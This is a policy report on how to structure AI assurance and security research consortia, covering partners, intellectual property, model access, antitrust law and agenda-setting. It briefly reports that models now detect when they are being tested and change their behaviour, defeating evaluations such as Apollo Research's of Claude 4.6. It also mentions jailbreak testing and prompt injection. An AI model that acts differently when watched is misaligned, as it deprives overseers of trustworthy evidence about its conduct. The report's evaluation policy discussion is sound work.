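### The British laboratory and its core partners

When the British government announced LASR in November 2024, it had already chosen most of the partners. The government partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, its National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute. Each partner has a set role, so LASR could begin without a membership drive or a dues formula.

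This form is probably the best of the four for research that depends on secret information. Intelligence staff can work with a few people they know, whereas NIST has to set up separate groups within a very large membership. But the government picks and pays the participants, so a university that disagrees with its priorities has little bargaining power.

The funding is also small for the job. The initial £8 million, split equally among Oxford, Belfast, the Turing Institute and Plexal, would give each about £2 million. The government expects companies to add to this, but companies deal with LASR mainly through Plexal and may hesitate to pay for a programme that others direct. They might pay more readily for a single project in which they have a say.

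Oxford's doctoral students typically need three or four years to finish. A founder who copies this model should guarantee the students' funding for that long, even if the rest of the programme comes up for renewal every year.

### Intellectual property

Members can prevent ownership disputes more easily if their agreement separates the intellectual property they bring ("background") from what they create together ("foreground"). A developer keeps ownership of the model it brings, but the members need to decide who may use a new method they create for testing it.

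Under CRADA law, a company normally keeps its own employees' inventions and gives the government a free licence to use them. For inventions by the laboratory's employees, the company can choose an exclusive licence in an agreed field. That works well with one partner, but in a consortium of 280, an exclusive licence for one member would shut out the other 279, so a consortium should normally promise all its members the same non-exclusive licence.

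Under the Department of Energy's sample terms, recipients can also own their inventions, and the government gets a licence. Recipients must report each invention promptly and manufacture any resulting product substantially in the United States. If they break the manufacturing rule, the department can take the patent without compensation. This could seriously hinder research on hardware that protects model weights, because factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips. The department can waive the rule if a company shows that American manufacture is not commercially feasible. A chip designer would be wise to request a waiver before the research begins.

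Patents matter less for much of AI assurance, which produces test questions, transcripts and measurements. The department offers two sets of terms for such data. Under the open terms, it gets "unlimited rights" in everything the team delivers, so it can publish the material and let anyone use it for any purpose. Under the proprietary terms, a company can mark trade secrets that it developed at its own expense, and the government generally needs permission to disclose them. A developer that delivered a model's weights under the open terms could give the government the right to release the model to anyone. The developer should instead offer researchers controlled access to the model and deliver only the findings.

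Kraprayoon's version would give the government "unlimited rights for government purposes", which combines two different rights. A right to use a test for government purposes might let federal agencies check the AI systems they buy, while an unlimited right would also let them give the test to the developer's competitors. Companies are much more likely to accept the narrower right, so the agreement should specify which one the government gets.

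The agreement should include an extra clause for test questions that forbids members to train on shared tests and names the people who may see them. If developers train a model on the questions, it can score well without having become safer or more capable, and the test is no longer reliable for anyone. CAISI has already negotiated research agreements with organisations such as METR, Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University that give it access to private tests and, in some cases, permission to share versions it has improved.

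### Publication

NIST's guidance to members deals with publicity and opinion pieces, so a university should ask before signing how it would clear a research paper, particularly one that criticises a method the consortium had endorsed. NIST promised in its original invitation to members, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), that the work would be "open and transparent". Control over publicity does not necessarily break that promise, but it could make an academic cautious.

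The Energy Department handles this better in its sample agreement, which encourages recipients to publish their results. It requires the department's approval only for press releases, and that approval may not be unreasonably withheld. The department can still review work that might need to be secret. A team that believes its findings are classifiable has to restrict access to them while the department decides. In most cases, if the department has not decided within 30 days of receiving the findings, the team no longer has to restrict access.

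Universities often give a sponsor 30 or 60 days to review a paper before submission, so that the sponsor can point out confidential information or apply for a patent. The sponsor cannot alter the conclusions, and the researchers may publish if it does not reply in time. A consortium could give its members the same kind of review. Findings that are dangerous in themselves would still need restrictions agreed in advance.

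### Access to unreleased models

Joining the NIST AI Consortium does not give members access to one another's unreleased models. CAISI arranges such access separately, through memorandums of understanding with individual developers. NIST said in March 2026 that these memorandums provide access to models before and after release and let CAISI share its results confidentially with the developer. The developer also waives its terms of service so that CAISI can try to jailbreak the model. Without the waiver, this testing could violate the terms that apply to ordinary customers.

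Keeping these arrangements separate from the general agreement makes sense because a developer will be far more willing to show an unreleased model to a few government testers than to 280 organisations, some of them competitors. But this leaves universities dependent on what the testing centre can tell them. A consortium could reduce that dependence by letting a few academics work inside the centre on the centre's terms.

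An access clause has to go well beyond a promise to "provide the model". It should cover at least these points:

- **Version.** A model without its safeguards shows what a thief could do with stolen weights. The finished product shows what a customer could do. Researchers studying safeguards need both.
- **Quantity.** A jailbreak may work once in a thousand attempts, so a limit of a few hundred questions could hide it.
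- **Timing.** Access that begins two days before release leaves no time to repair what the researchers find.
- **Monitoring.** A company that reads the researchers' questions can fix those particular weaknesses before the final test. Its model would then look safer than it is against a new attacker, so researchers need to keep some questions private.
- **Reporting.** The parties should decide who hears about a serious flaw, and how soon, before anyone finds one.

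Developers have legitimate reasons to resist some of this. A model version without safeguards is dangerous if it leaks, and the company needs some monitoring to detect a stolen account. As a compromise, the company could record the researchers' activity but let only a small security team read the records, not the engineers who train the model.

### Foreign members

The legal form can determine whether foreign organisations may take part. NIST encourages them to apply to its consortium and screens them the same way as other applicants, though its national security groups may be harder to join. The Energy Department bars foreign entities from its Genesis agreements, even as subcontractors, unless it grants a waiver. All work under those agreements must also take place in the United States unless an official agrees otherwise.

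The department counts an organisation as foreign if it is neither set up to do business in the United States nor physically present there. A British company with a real American subsidiary could therefore qualify through it. The department disqualifies any participant owned or controlled from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Belarus, wherever it is based, and can add countries to the list on its own authority. Its decisions after a security review cannot be appealed.

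The University of Oxford could apply to join the NIST consortium but would probably need a waiver to join a research team under terms like those of Genesis. Some restrictions are reasonable for a consortium on AI security, but in one that studies whether tests predict failures, a ban on foreign members would exclude useful researchers and do little to protect anyone, since the methods would eventually be public. A founder could admit foreign members to the consortium and restrict only the projects that involve sensitive material.

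Members should also know what happens when a member's ownership changes. If a foreign investor buys a start-up halfway through a project, the other members need to be able to suspend its access quickly without stopping everyone else's work.

### Leaving and closing down

A company will join more readily if it can leave easily, but other members cannot plan long research around a partner that may leave next month. SEMATECH's founders had to give two years' notice before leaving. Under the sample Genesis agreement, either side can withdraw after 30 days for any reason, and the department can also end the project if the team misses a milestone.

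Early termination can be expensive for the team doing the work. Suppose a team has a $600,000 award, divided into four equal milestones, and the department ends it without cause halfway through the third. The team has received $300,000 for the first two milestones. It can bill about $75,000 for its work on the third, but a government official decides how much of that to pay, if anything. A university that had hired a researcher for the full term would have to cover the rest of the salary itself.

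The notice a member must give before leaving should probably depend on what it contributes. Organisations that only attend meetings can leave at once without harming anyone. Those that supply staff, computing power or model access should commit to staying until the current project ends, or for perhaps six months if the project will run longer than that. The agreement should let a departing member keep using results from its time in the consortium, but require it to return or destroy other members' confidential data.

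It is harder to decide what happens to data the departing member supplied. Suppose a developer provides usage records for a study of whether tests predict failures, then leaves when the early results look bad for its model. If it can withdraw the records, it can stop the study. The agreement should let researchers finish any analysis they have begun and keep the records securely for long enough to check the published findings. Some developers may refuse to sign on those terms, but it is better to learn that before the study starts.

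Governments also need a way to leave, and one objection to Natcast was that its contract had no clause letting the government end it at will. Such a clause protects taxpayers at some risk to members, who can limit the damage from a termination by agreeing at the start who would take over the data, equipment and unfinished projects. A university or an established non-profit could hold them so that members could continue the work at their own expense.

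## Keeping cooperation among rivals lawful

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, limits what competitors in a consortium may decide together, even if every member agrees to the terms. It gives them a lot of freedom to research AI assurance and security together, but much less to decide jointly when to release a product.

### Which activities carry the most risk

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Judges usually treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the law. States and private parties can also sue, and a private plaintiff who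 wins damages normally receives three times the loss.

Joint research can break the law because rivals can use it to compete less. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, two firms that set their research budgets together sometimes do less research and both earn more. Research meetings also give competitors a chance to discuss prices and launch dates.

Publishing a shared test carries little legal risk, because every developer and customer can use it. The risk grows if members agree to sell only models that pass, or keep a competitor from taking the test. Pooling money for research is usually lawful too, but it becomes harder to defend if members promise to stop their own work on the subject, or if nearly every company able to do the research is a member.

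The risk of exchanging unreleased results depends on what they reveal. A description of a new jailbreak reveals little about a company's plans, but a test score for an unreleased model may show competitors how good the model is and roughly when it will go on sale. If the score is poor, competitors might delay a launch or price cut they would otherwise have rushed.

Agreeing to delay a product carries the most legal risk of these activities because it directly restricts output, and a good motive may not excuse it. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. AI companies would therefore need to show that their agreement helps competition. This is much easier for a shared test, which can let buyers compare products, than for an agreement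 to delay.

### What the cooperative research acts protect

Federal antitrust policy was hostile to joint industrial research through much of the 1960s and 1970s, according to Mowery's article in Issues in Science and Technology. Congress eased this policy with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 and extended the Act to joint production in 1993. American firms formed 575 research joint ventures from 1985 to 1994, and SEMATECH was among those that registered under the Act. Firms might have formed many of these ventures without the Act. Only three production ventures had registered under the 1993 extension by the time Mowery wrote in 1998.

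The Act's broad definition of a joint venture covers experiments, systematic study, the testing of engineering techniques and prototypes, and the exchange of research information. Members may also run shared laboratories, apply for patents and license the results. Designing a test for AI agents or comparing ways to protect model weights would probably qualify.

Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, considering its effects on competition, including competition in research, rather than treat it as illegal in itself. This protection is automatic but covers only those making or carrying out a contract, so two laboratories that exchange results after an informal phone call may not have it.

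The Act also replaces triple damages with single damages, but only for ventures that register. To register, a venture sends the Department of Justice and the FTC a letter within 90 days of signing a written agreement, according to the department's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*. The letter lists the venture's members and objectives and comes with a draft notice for the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The department publishes the notice, which names the members and describes the research in general terms, and keeps the rest of the filing confidential. The venture must file again within 90 days of any change in its membership or objectives. A registered consortium that admitted members twice a year, as NIST's does, would have to file about that often.

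Suppose customers prove that a venture cost them $10 million. The venture would owe $10 million if it had registered and $30 million if it had not, before interest and legal costs. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on recovery* (2001) applies the lower figure only to conduct within the scope of the notification and to claims filed after the notification takes effect. A venture that registered a cybersecurity test and then coordinated release dates would still face triple damages for that coordination.

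Registration does not mean that the government has approved the venture. Enforcers and anyone the venture harms can still sue. The Act's definition excludes exchanges of information on costs, sales, prices or marketing that the research does not reasonably require. It also excludes agreements to divide a market or to restrict how members market or supply their products. Such conduct is not always illegal, but the Act does not protect it.

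Standards bodies can register under the Act if they use open, balanced procedures with a right of appeal and decide by consensus. The Act protects the body but not the participating companies. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might not qualify if its founders kept control of its decisions.

### The European exemption

The European Union exempts categories of research agreements in advance, without requiring registration. Under Commission Regulation 2023/1066, which runs until 2035, competitors generally qualify if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25%. They must all have full access to the final results, for further research and for commercial use. An agreement generally loses the exemption if it fixes prices, limits output, or stops members from doing independent research in unrelated fields or after the project ends.

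This gives small companies more certainty than the American Act, which has no market-share limit but never declares a venture lawful in advance. It would probably help the largest AI developers less, because their combined share could easily exceed 25%. An agreement above the limit may still be lawful, but its members have to judge for themselves whether the benefits are large enough.

American antitrust agencies issued guidelines in 2000 that normally presumed a collaboration lawful if its members together had no more than 20% of the market or, for research, if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for theirs. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024.

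### Felstead's analysis of cooperation among laboratories

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, by the lawyer Nicholas Felstead, predicts that most safety cooperation would survive a legal challenge. Testing one another's models, sharing incident reports and building models for use in safety tests all seem fairly safe legally. Felstead worries that companies will avoid this work anyway, because an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance in 2024.

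There is little evidence that this fear has stopped particular projects. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models that were already public. They may have left out unreleased models for legal reasons, but companies also have commercial reasons not to show a rival an unfinished product.

Felstead takes the hardest case, a pause in development, from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have met certain safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the companies come to pause:

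- If each company decides for itself, even under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause together, a court may well treat it as an illegal restriction on output.
- If each company signs separately with the same auditor and promises to stop when the auditor reports a rival's failure, one company's result still holds back another's product. Independent, objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason, but they could lose.
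- If a law or regulation requires the pause, companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. The company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting a rival would presumably need the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks the resulting agreement might be illegal.

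Felstead considers several remedies. Congress could extend the cooperative research acts to pauses that follow a specific safety trigger, provided the process was transparent, time-limited and open to review. It could also exempt exchanges of information about the risks of advanced models, much as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act does for cyber threats. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would cover any information or assistance "relating to a frontier model risk" if the purpose was to investigate or reduce that risk. Felstead favours this approach, but the bill's wording is loose enough that a company could argue its launch date relates to a risk.

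Agencies could act faster than Congress by issuing new guidelines or a policy statement, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. But guidance does not stop private lawsuits, and a later administration can withdraw it. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan. The department may answer that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable answer describes only its present intentions. A business review letter is probably the most useful remedy for a consortium, because it addresses the consortium's own project and does not depend on Congress.

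### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. Altman's position is reasonable for shared testing, but agreeing on the pace of development would be much riskier without legal protection.

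Six days after the essay, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged agreement as public. The plaintiffs point to the approving replies that the other three companies' leaders gave Amodei on the day of the essay. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paid subscribers nationwide.

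The complaint also cites a July 2026 statement by senior staff at several laboratories about the pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

To win, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement, and publicly supporting the same idea may not amount to one. Even if they do, the cooperative research acts would probably not help the companies, because the alleged agreement concerns the pace of their products and not a research contract. No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

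The government has shown little enthusiasm for a waiver. Giving a personal opinion, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Another senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article described the exemption companies were seeking as broad, whereas Amodei had called for a narrow one.

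Before Amodei's essay, senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, Semafor's Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. The White House accord of September only encourages companies to cooperate, so it would probably not protect them from a private lawsuit.

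In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The most common answer in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that companies need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought Congress might write rules that technology would soon make outdated, while agencies could revise guidance more easily. That expert also cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies should not trade competition for safety at all. At least one respondent would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

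The Chamber chose the panel and did not publish a count of the answers, so the result is only a rough guide to expert opinion. The question was about slowing products down. If most of these experts see no need for an exemption even for that, a consortium that only does research has a weak case for one.

Official guidance is still missing. The Justice Department and the FTC were revising their collaboration guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), but they do not appear to have published a new version by early December.

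### Four laboratories and one shared test

Suppose four AI laboratories each pay $2 million to develop a test of whether AI agents can break into company networks. They also want to share results on unreleased models. Building the test is legally simpler than sharing the results. They sign a contract that leaves each laboratory free to do its own research and release products when it chooses. If they sign on 1 March, they have until 30 May to file a notice of the agreement. They should file at once, because the limit on damages begins only after the notice is published.

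Exchanging results needs more care. The laboratories could hire an outside administrator, such as a university or a non-profit evaluator, to run the test. The Frontier Model Forum would be a weaker choice, since the companies under test might sit on its board. The administrator would give each laboratory its own full results. It would tell the others which attacks worked and how to defend against them, but leave out the models' names and expected release dates.

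In such a small group, even an average can show a laboratory how it compares with its rivals. If the four models score 62, 70, 74 and 90, the average is 74. The laboratory that scored 90 can work out that the other three average about 69 and infer that it is well ahead. If only two laboratories submit models in a given month, each can calculate the other's score exactly. The administrator should therefore withhold even the average until the models are on sale, unless many more developers join.

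| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside administrator | Laboratories seeing one another's unreleased models and raw results | Laboratories could use the administrator to arrange a joint delay |
| Aggregated data | Competitors learning whose model is weak or nearly ready | A small group can work out a good deal from an average |
| Counsel present | Meetings drifting towards prices, customers or launch dates | Private conversations afterwards |
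| Open publication | The four shutting smaller developers out of the test | Dangerous test questions still have to stay private |

For questions that are too dangerous to publish, the administrator could offer the test to any qualified developer on equal terms.

The hardest case would arise if one laboratory's model turned out to be very good at breaking into networks. The other laboratories might want everyone to postpone similar models, and the lawyer at the meeting should stop that discussion. The administrator can warn the developer and, if the contract allows it, CAISSI. Each laboratory then decides alone whether to delay and records its reasons. If the laboratories believe only a joint delay would be safe, they can ask the government to require one.

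Before the exchange begins, the laboratories could also describe it to the Justice Department and request a business review letter. They would need to apply early, since a model may be on sale before the department replies. In the meantime, they could build the test and try it on models already public.

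## Setting the shared research agenda

Members that can lawfully work together still have to agree on what to study. A developer may want defences for a product it is about to sell, a university wants questions substantial enough for a doctorate, and a government wants to know what the next model will be able to do. No consortium can fund all of this research, so it needs a procedure for choosing. Six procedures are common, and many consortia combine them.

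| Procedure | Who speaks | How disagreements end | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government direction | Officials, after asking for advice | Whoever controls the public money decides | Public needs without a customer, and the government's own missions |
| Programme manager | One expert with a budget | The manager decides, within limits set by the agency's leaders | Ambitious projects with a definite goal |
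| Member vote | Organisations that pay fees | Members count votes | Problems that many members already have |
| Expert survey | Researchers, separately | The organisers average the ratings | Practical work in fields where many people reply |
| Consensus meeting | Invited experts, together | Drafters revise the text until most people accept it | Long lists without a ranking |
| Industrial use case | Companies with a system to fix | The company judges whether the result meets its need | Failures that engineers can reproduce and count |

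### Officials and programme managers

Officials usually start setting an agenda by asking agencies, companies and researchers what is missing. They then publish priorities and fund projects that match. In 2026, for example, the National Science Foundation and DARPA began a programme called AI Forge in close collaboration with CAISI. NSF says the programme aims to make AI more reliable in high-stakes settings, understandable to its operators, and secure "in contested environments". These aims closely match the research programme that the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a year earlier. The agencies published a report along with a request for information, the usual way for a US agency to collect outside views.

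Officials can choose research that no customer would buy, so this procedure is attractive for studying failures that involve several developers' agents. But officials also choose with their own missions in mind. AI Forge exists to serve national security, so it may study hospitals' problems with AI mainly when they resemble military ones.

Official priorities can also go out of date. Kraprayoon suggests that each year the NSF and the White House's science office publish a survey of progress in AI assurance and security and name the most pressing challenges. Every agency that funds AI research would help write the national plans and explain what its expertise could add.

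DARPA leaves much more of the choice to individuals. Its programme managers typically join from universities or industry for a few years. A manager picks a problem, talks to people who might solve it, and asks the agency's leaders for a budget. The leaders expect answers to questions that George Heilmeier, a former director, drew up in the 1970s. These include how people handle the problem today, what is new in the proposed approach, who would care if it worked, and how to check progress midway. The manager then chooses research teams and can stop funding those that miss their milestones.

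A single manager can back an idea that a committee would find too strange, and can change course without a vote. But the programme then depends heavily on one person's taste and contacts. Rival companies would also struggle to find a manager they all trust, so the manager should probably come from outside the member companies and serve a fixed term.

Kraprayoon proposes spreading funding decisions among many junior managers. Early-career researchers would serve fixed terms awarding small, fast grants, and those who did well could move up to larger programmes. The scheme would cost about $40 million a year, including fellowships for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. It is a sensible way to try more ideas, but it takes years to tell whether research was worthwhile, so agencies might end up promoting the managers who processed grants most smoothly.

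### How industry boards vote at the NSF centres

Since 1980 the NSF's Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers have let companies vote on what universities study. Companies, non-profits and government agencies pay annual fees into a shared fund, and university researchers carry out the research. The NSF's money mostly pays for administration.

The paying members form an industry advisory board. According to NSF's *Center Calendar*, boards meet twice a year to discuss progress and select projects. NSF's *Sample First IAB Meeting Agenda* lays out a two-day meeting:

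1. Researchers present up to ten projects, each with a budget, milestones and promised results for the first year.
2. After each presentation, and before the next one starts, members fill in a form about it.
3. In the late afternoon the members meet without the researchers. They discuss the day and how they will vote, and elect a chair.
4. The next morning everyone can go through the forms together, if the board agrees.
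5. The members meet alone again, apart from NSF staff. They discuss the projects, vote, and write a funding recommendation.
6. The board reports to the centre's directors, who are university researchers.

Ten presentations in four hours allow 24 minutes each, including questions, so a project that is easy to explain has an advantage. The forms, which record each member's level of interest and comments, partly compensate for the short time. Each member has to write down an opinion before hearing what the largest company thinks, and the researchers learn what would persuade a doubtful member to support their project.

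Boards can also send a project back for changes. Wright State University's *How Does it Work?* describes a centre where a mentor briefs the board on each topic and members vote to accept, reject or revise it. In practice, the board has mostly decided by discussion and consensus.

Votes follow money, up to a limit. Under the rules in an archived call for proposals from the NSF, a full fee buys one vote and half a fee buys half a vote, but no member can have more than two. The call includes a worked example with a full fee of $50,000:

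| Member | Pays | Votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company C | $150,000 | 2 | 21% |
| Company B | $100,000 | 2 | 21% |
| Company F | $75,000 | 1.5 | 16% |
| Company A, a non-profit and a government agency | $50,000 each | 1 each | 11% each |
| Company D and a start-up | $25,000 each | 0.5 each | 5% each |

Without the cap, Company C would have 29% of the votes. The cap keeps any one company from dominating, but the three largest payers together still have 58%, enough to win every vote if they agree. A start-up owned by one of the centre's professors can pay a fee but cannot vote. The NSF also forbids any voting method that lets one member fund its favourite project alone, because it regards that as contract work.

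An AI consortium would have to change the NSF rule that gives no votes for contributions in kind. Under that rule, a developer that offered access to its models instead of cash would have no vote, even though the consortium might need that access more than anything else.

*Metrics from the IUCRC Evaluation Project* (McGowen, 2017) reported that evaluators who sat in on meetings found the forms and weighted votes worked well together, while centres with improvised selection procedures suffered. The evaluators did not run a controlled comparison, but they had followed the programme since the 1980s and could observe many boards.

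According to McGowen's figures for 2015–16, a typical member saw about 21% of its centre's projects as so important that it would almost certainly have done the same work itself within a couple of years. It saw about 40% as relevant but less pressing, and about 40% as irrelevant to it. The 21% is a rare estimate of how much shared research a member would have done anyway. The share of projects that at least one member would have done could be much higher, since different members probably had different projects in mind. Only about 40% of members answer the survey, and they may be the more satisfied ones.

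The average member stays for 3.8 years, about as long as a doctorate takes, and so has little reason to vote for research that will produce results after it leaves. Cohen and colleagues found in a 1994 study that most university-industry centres concentrated on fairly near-term problems, according to Mowery's article in Issues in Science and Technology.

The NSF programme may soon cover some AI security. NSF's *Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI* describes a possible centre that is still being planned. According to NSF's *Joining a Center*, the programme has paused proposals and expected to publish new rules later in 2026 if funding allowed. A founder can copy the voting procedure without waiting for the new rules.

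### The 2025 expert survey

Paying members vote for the research they need, which may not be the research that would prevent the most harm. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, tried to identify the latter by surveying researchers. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people rated at least one area.

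Respondents picked the fields they knew and rated areas within them from 1 to 5 on two statements. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. They left out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either statement and ranked the other 76.

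| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 8 | Security of systems with many agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
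| 14 | Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 |
| 31 | Securing weights and managing encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 |
| 51 | Defence against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training finds good solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Respondents preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. Six of the top ten areas involve better tests for dangerous abilities, and the bottom three are all about the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

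Weight security's rank depends heavily on the scoring rule. Respondents rated it more important than evaluation methods but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. The gap between importance and tractability was even wider for controlling access to a model's weights and interfaces, which scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. A government that could spend $200 million over ten years should therefore repeat the tractability question using its own budget.

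Some of the top rankings depend on very few respondents. Only three rated the importance of the first-ranked area. If a fourth had given it a 3, its score would have dropped to 19.13, tying it for fourth place. One respondent worried that research on how to forecast AI abilities could help developers build dangerous ones, a risk that neither statement measures. The result for evaluation methods is much firmer, with 14 ratings for importance, 15 for tractability and little disagreement.

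The survey also cannot rank areas that too few respondents rated because they didn't know them, which excluded every area in privacy, fairness, ethics and accountability. O'Brien and colleagues found their experts largely by inviting people whose papers they had used as examples of each area, so many respondents were probably rating their own field. Because the answers were anonymous, the researchers could not check for that bias. Only one respondent gave government as a main affiliation.

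A consortium could run a better survey fairly cheaply. It could pay people to reply, ask each respondent to rate some areas outside their own speciality, and publish the number of ratings next to each rank. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest modest payments. To deal with bias towards people's own fields, they propose inviting a broader sample or asking respondents to state their expertise. They would also like to update a future version continuously.

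### What the Singapore meetings agreed on

Experts at a consensus meeting have to answer one another's objections, unlike experts who fill in a survey separately. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. Participants included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and several government testing institutes.

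*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) began as a draft by a committee of eight researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and on existing agendas from companies, academics and agencies. All participants commented on the draft in writing and in person. The text went through several rounds of changes to bring out the points of broad agreement.

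The result has three parts. Risk assessment covers audits, forecasts of AI's effects, more precise measurement, and secure facilities where outsiders can test a model without exposing company secrets. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying that it does. Control covers monitoring systems in use, tracking AI across society, and helping society adapt.

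The document does not rank these topics or estimate what they would cost, so a funder with $10 million would still have to decide which to leave out. It aims to be "inclusive of both terminology and research topic suggestions", which probably helped a hundred people agree. The committee's eight members had more influence than they would have had in a vote, because everyone else was responding to their draft.

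A consortium can make more direct use of the document's list of "areas of mutual interest", which covers research that developers would gain from sharing even with competitors. Examples include risk thresholds, some evaluations and ways to verify that others are keeping their commitments. The document compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. A topic on this list has at least passed a first check on whether rivals might share the work.

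A second meeting in May 2026 had participants from 13 countries and a steering committee of 14 that included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) moves society's ability to withstand failures and misuse from the control section to a separate fourth part. The reason given is that misuse and malfunctions have grown despite efforts to prevent them.

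The new version also sorts priorities into seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, and openly released models. For AI agents, the priorities include testing several agents together and defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Prompt injection had tied with jailbreaks for 51st place in the expert survey. The two documents cover different questions, but the contrast may also be due to companies putting many more agents to work since early 2025.

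Some priorities address problems that had barely appeared a year earlier. Models have begun to detect tests and change their behaviour in response. Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6 and concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Evaluation researchers therefore have to work out how to disguise a test as well as what to include in it.

In other areas, more research may not be the main need. The 2026 document describes the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material as comparatively mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to standardise and adopt the methods. It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Before adding a topic to the agenda, a founder should check whether it mainly needs more research, because a purchasing rule or a shared standard may do more than another research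 project.

### Starting from an industrial problem

Confiance.ai, a French programme that ran from 2021 to 2024 on about €45 million, took its research questions from factories and products. Renault brought the problem of checking car welds from photographs, and Air Liquide wanted to count gas cylinders automatically. The founding members included Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo, along with the public research institutes CEA and Inria. IRT SystemX, a technology research institute near Paris, coordinated the work.

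A use-case project usually starts when a company describes the task, supplies data and says which mistakes it cannot accept. Researchers turn these requirements into a question they can test, such as whether a weld-inspection system still works when a photograph is blurred or badly lit. They then compare several methods on the company's data. The company's engineers decide whether any is good enough for the factory, and the successful methods go into a toolkit that other members can use.

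This procedure settles many disagreements with evidence, because the bad welds a system misses are easy to count. It also gives each project a user from the first day. The drawback is that companies bring the problems they already have, in systems they are willing to show to others. Many of the French use cases involved AI trained for one narrow task, and a method that works on photographs of welds may not help much with a general-purpose agent that writes code and sends emails.

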